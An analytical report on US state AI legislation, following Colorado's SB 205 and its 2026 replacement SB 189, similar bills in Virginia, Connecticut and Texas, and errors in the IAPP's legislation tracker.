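Governor Jared Polis signed SB 205 on 17 May 2024, with "reservations", according to EPIC. Its main duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, and MultiState pointed out at the time that this left two legislative sessions in which to change them. The title of SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed* shows that the software industry also wanted changes.

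### Virginia and Connecticut in 2025

By February 2025, legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced bills that followed Colorado's approach, according to Inside Privacy's *State Legislatures Consider New Wave of 2025 AI Legislation*. The bills generally shared SB 205's duty of care, notices to consumers and reports to the state attorney general. In the same month, MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* counted ten states with similar bills. The counts probably differ because the two publishers judged similarity differently.

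Virginia came closest to enacting a similar law. Its HB 2094 covered high-risk systems used in consequential decisions and, like Colorado's SB 205, divided the duties between developers and deployers. According to Baker Botts' *Virginia Legislature Passes First AI Bill of 2025*, developers would have had to disclose a system's risks, limitations and intended purposes, along with what they had done to reduce algorithmic discrimination. In its review of the 2025 session, the IAPP judged the bill similar to the Colorado law but with fewer requirements.

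Virginia's senate passed the lighter version by 21 votes to 19 on 19 February, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*. In a statement quoted in Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, Youngkin objected to a "rigid framework" that would most burden small firms and startups without large legal departments. The bill would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

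In Connecticut, Maroney promised to "stay as close as possible to the Colorado bill" with his 2025 version of SB 2, but after the session the IAPP called that version much more expansive than Colorado's law. Both descriptions could be fair, since the bill had a core of rules on automated decisions but was also partly a "grab-bag" bill. It passed the senate, as its predecessor had, and the session ended without a house vote.

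Engine names Texas as the third notable state with a framework parallel to Colorado's. The law Texas eventually enacted, HB 149, prohibits intentional discrimination but has no duty of care like Colorado's. After HB 149 passed, the IAPP still described Colorado's law as the most prominent cross-sectoral law that any state had enacted.

### Counting the bills with scope D

The March 2026 chart is the best available measure of how many similar bills were pending at one time. The table lists every active row with a D and shows which organisations have at least one marked duty.

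| State | Bills with scope D | Who has marked duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | AB 1018; SB 420 | Developers and deployers |
| Hawaii | HB 2500 | Developers and deployers |
| Hawaii | SB 59 | Deployers |
| Hawaii | SB 2967 | Deployers and distributors |
| Illinois | SB 2203 | Deployers |
| Massachusetts | HB 94; HB 97 | Developers and deployers |
| Nebraska | LB 642 | Developers and deployers |
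| New York | AB 768 / SB 1962; AB 3265; AB 8884 / SB 1169; AB 9654 | Developers and deployers |
| New York | AB 3356 | Developers |
| Oklahoma | HB 1916 | Deployers |
| Vermont | HB 340; HB 341 | Developers and deployers |
| Washington | SB 6120 / HB 2157 | Developers and deployers |
| Washington | SB 6284 / HB 2667 | Deployers |

Thirteen of the 19 rows have duties for both developers and deployers, as SB 205 did. The other six are less like it in structure. Illinois's SB 2203, for instance, has eight filled cells, as many as SB 205, but all apply only to deployers. If it became law, the letting agency in the rental example would have duties, but the company that built the scoring software apparently would not.

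The number of states is probably a better guide to the Act's spread than the number of rows. New York accounts for five of the 19 rows, and the two Massachusetts bills have identical scope letters and marks. The rows also come from different years. The IAPP's links for Hawaii's SB 59 and Oklahoma's HB 1916 go to the 2025 session, while those for Hawaii's SB 2967 and HB 2500 go to 2026. The total therefore counts bills still pending in March 2026, some of which may have sat in committee for a year.

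Scope D also doesn't cover discrimination, which has its own duty column. A bill that required the letting agency to tell applicants about the rental score and hear their appeals would get a D, even if nobody had to check whether the score disadvantaged Black applicants. Texas's HB 149, by contrast, has the letter A and no D, but appears to have a nondiscrimination mark.

Seven of the 19 rows also have other scope letters, so some of their marks may not relate to the kind of system SB 205 regulated.

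Even a close match in the chart would not prove that one legislature copied another, because both sponsors may have worked from a third text or responded to the same concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2024 report treats the governance of AI in consequential decisions as a general approach, with its own common duties and consumer rights. The Colorado and Connecticut sponsors worked together, and Maroney announced that he intended to follow the Colorado text, which is direct evidence of borrowing. The chart contains no such evidence for any bill.

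### The bills that drop out

The March chart also leaves out most of what happened in 2025. Neither HB 2094 nor Connecticut's SB 2 has a row, although they were two of the most important bills of this type. The two bills listed as inactive are both linked to the 2026 session, so the chart seems to drop bills that failed in earlier sessions.

Virginia has two rows in the March chart, one for SB 245, with the scope letter A and an asterisk, and one for HB 713 and SB 365, with the letter F for frontier models. Connecticut has only SB 5, with F and G, and Texas has only HB 149. So the counts of 19 rows and nine states include none of the three states that Engine singled out as following Colorado's path in 2025.

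Comparing successive editions would help, because a bill missing from the newest chart would still be in an older one. In its description of the launch edition, Baker Botts mentions active bills in California and New York and says that generative AI bills were among the most common types in 2024. The description does not list the bills by scope, so there is no comparable count for that year.

The similar counts from MultiState (ten states in February 2025) and the chart (nine in March 2026) are weak evidence that interest held roughly steady, because they use different criteria and the second includes many bills left over from the first year. Steady interest would also conflict with Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's finding that broad proposals had become less common.

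### How Colorado replaced SB 205

Colorado's legislators spent two years trying to change the law before it took effect. A task force provided for in SB 205 reviewed the law and delivered its recommendations before the 2025 session. In the last days of that session, senators including Rodriguez proposed amendments that would have softened the requirements and given every organisation more time, with the longest extensions for small ones. The session ended before a vote, according to the IAPP.

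Polis then called a special session. Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that the governor asked legislators to reduce the law's fiscal and economic costs. They could not agree on substantive changes and only moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis later replaced the task force with his own working group, which helped write SB 189.

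In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, arguing that it violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. The US Department of Justice moved to intervene on xAI's side. EPIC noted that the requirements on algorithmic discrimination were a particular target, and that SB 189 might make some or all of the claims moot by removing many of the disputed provisions.

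Polis signed SB 189 on 14 May 2026. The table below uses accounts by Duball, EPIC and Zweifel-Keegan to compare SB 189 with the marks the IAPP gave SB 205.

| Chart column | Mark for SB 205 | What SB 189 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Programme and documentation | 1,2 | No risk-management programme |
| Assessments | 1,2 | No impact assessments |
| General notice | 1,2 | A public notice can satisfy the duty to notify people before use |
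| Labelling/notification | 1 | Notice that the deployer uses a covered system in its decisions |
| Explanation/incident reporting | 1,2 | A plain-language description of an adverse decision, but no reports to the attorney general |
| Developer documentation | 2 | Information on intended and harmful uses, types of training data and human oversight |
| Opt out/appeal | 1 | Human review of an adverse decision in some cases |
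| Nondiscrimination | 1,2 | No duty of care |

If the IAPP adds SB 189, Colorado's replacement law, to the chart, the row should keep its D but will probably lose the marks under assessments and nondiscrimination. The law would then be a clear example of a scope D law without a nondiscrimination duty.

### The arguments for and against the change

The main arguments for SB 189 were cost and Colorado's isolation. Brittany Morris Saunders, who heads the Colorado Technology Association and sat on the governor's working group, told Duball that the bill was a compromise and more workable for startups, small businesses and employers. The working group said it wanted to avoid leaving Colorado "on an island". That description was reasonable by then, since Virginia's governor had vetoed that state's version and no other state had a law like SB 205. But Colorado's isolation could also be an argument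 against SB 189, because some state has to go first if others are to learn from it.

EPIC argued that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements. It also objected that SB 189 exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decisions and does not let individuals sue. The old law did not let individuals sue either, and EPIC had criticised it in 2024 for leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Rodriguez was also unhappy with the result, telling Colorado Public Radio that he had "whittled this bill down" and that it was no longer as comprehensive.

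The rental example shows most clearly what Colorado lost. Suppose the agency rejects an applicant who scored 58. Under SB 189, the applicant should learn what part the software played and how to correct a mistaken eviction filing, and may be able to get a human to reconsider. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the right to correct does not cover scores and predictions themselves. None of these rights would reveal that the model gives Black applicants lower scores on average. Someone would have to compare the results for many applicants to discover that, and SB 205's annual impact assessment would have been an occasion to do so.

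EPIC's criticism therefore seems right about group-level discrimination, even if SB 189 gives individual applicants much of what SB 205 would have given them. The industry's claims about cost are harder to judge. Nobody ever had to comply with SB 205, so there is no record of what compliance would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

SB 189 is stricter than SB 205 in one respect. According to Zweifel-Keegan, its duties apply to organisations of any size, whereas SB 205 exempted many small deployers from some duties. A small agency that rejects everyone below 60 would still have to give the notices and explanations that SB 189 requires.

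### SB 189 in late 2026

SB 189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Colorado Department of Law must adopt implementing rules before then. The department published draft rules on 11 August 2026. As Byte Back (2026) explains, the draft rules set out when a system "materially influences" a decision, what a deployer must disclose after an adverse outcome and what counts as meaningful human review.

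The first of these matters most, because SB 189 covers a system only if it materially influences a consequential decision. The output has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. An agency with a fixed cut-off of 60 would clearly meet that test. If its staff glanced at the score after reading the whole application, coverage could depend on the final wording of the rules.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind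 later enforcement decisions, and complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but warned that they would let deployers escape responsibility.

On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start the same day. They are narrower than Colorado's law in one way, because they apply only when a business decides without meaningful human involvement, while Colorado's law also covers tools that guide or assist a human decision. But California generally requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The AI chart has no row for these regulations or for Connecticut's privacy amendments.

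### Outdated and mistaken entries

The tracker's directory does not reflect the first change to SB 205, the Colorado AI Act. The directory page, which the IAPP last updated on 6 October 2025, still lists an effective date of 1 February 2026. Legislators had moved the date to 30 June in a special session in August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Connecticut passed Senate in 2024*.

The same update of the directory included California's SB 53, which the governor had signed only a week earlier. This suggests that the IAPP tracked new laws more closely than amendments to old ones. A company that relied on the directory would have prepared five months too early, which could have cost it money but is better than preparing too late.

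The March 2026 chart has no column for effective dates, so it could not repeat or correct this mistake. But in the IAPP's news coverage, Duball's article on SB 189 reports both the delay to 30 June and the later move to 2027.

The other mistake is in the entry for Virginia's HB 713 and SB 365, a 2026 bill on frontier models, which links to HB 2094 from the 2025 session. Most likely, someone reused HB 2094's row and changed the bill number but not the link, which would make the link all that remains of HB 2094 in the chart.

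Official documents also contain small slips like these. The Colorado Department of Law's statement on the draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), refers to the repealed act as SB 24-204 instead of SB 24-205.
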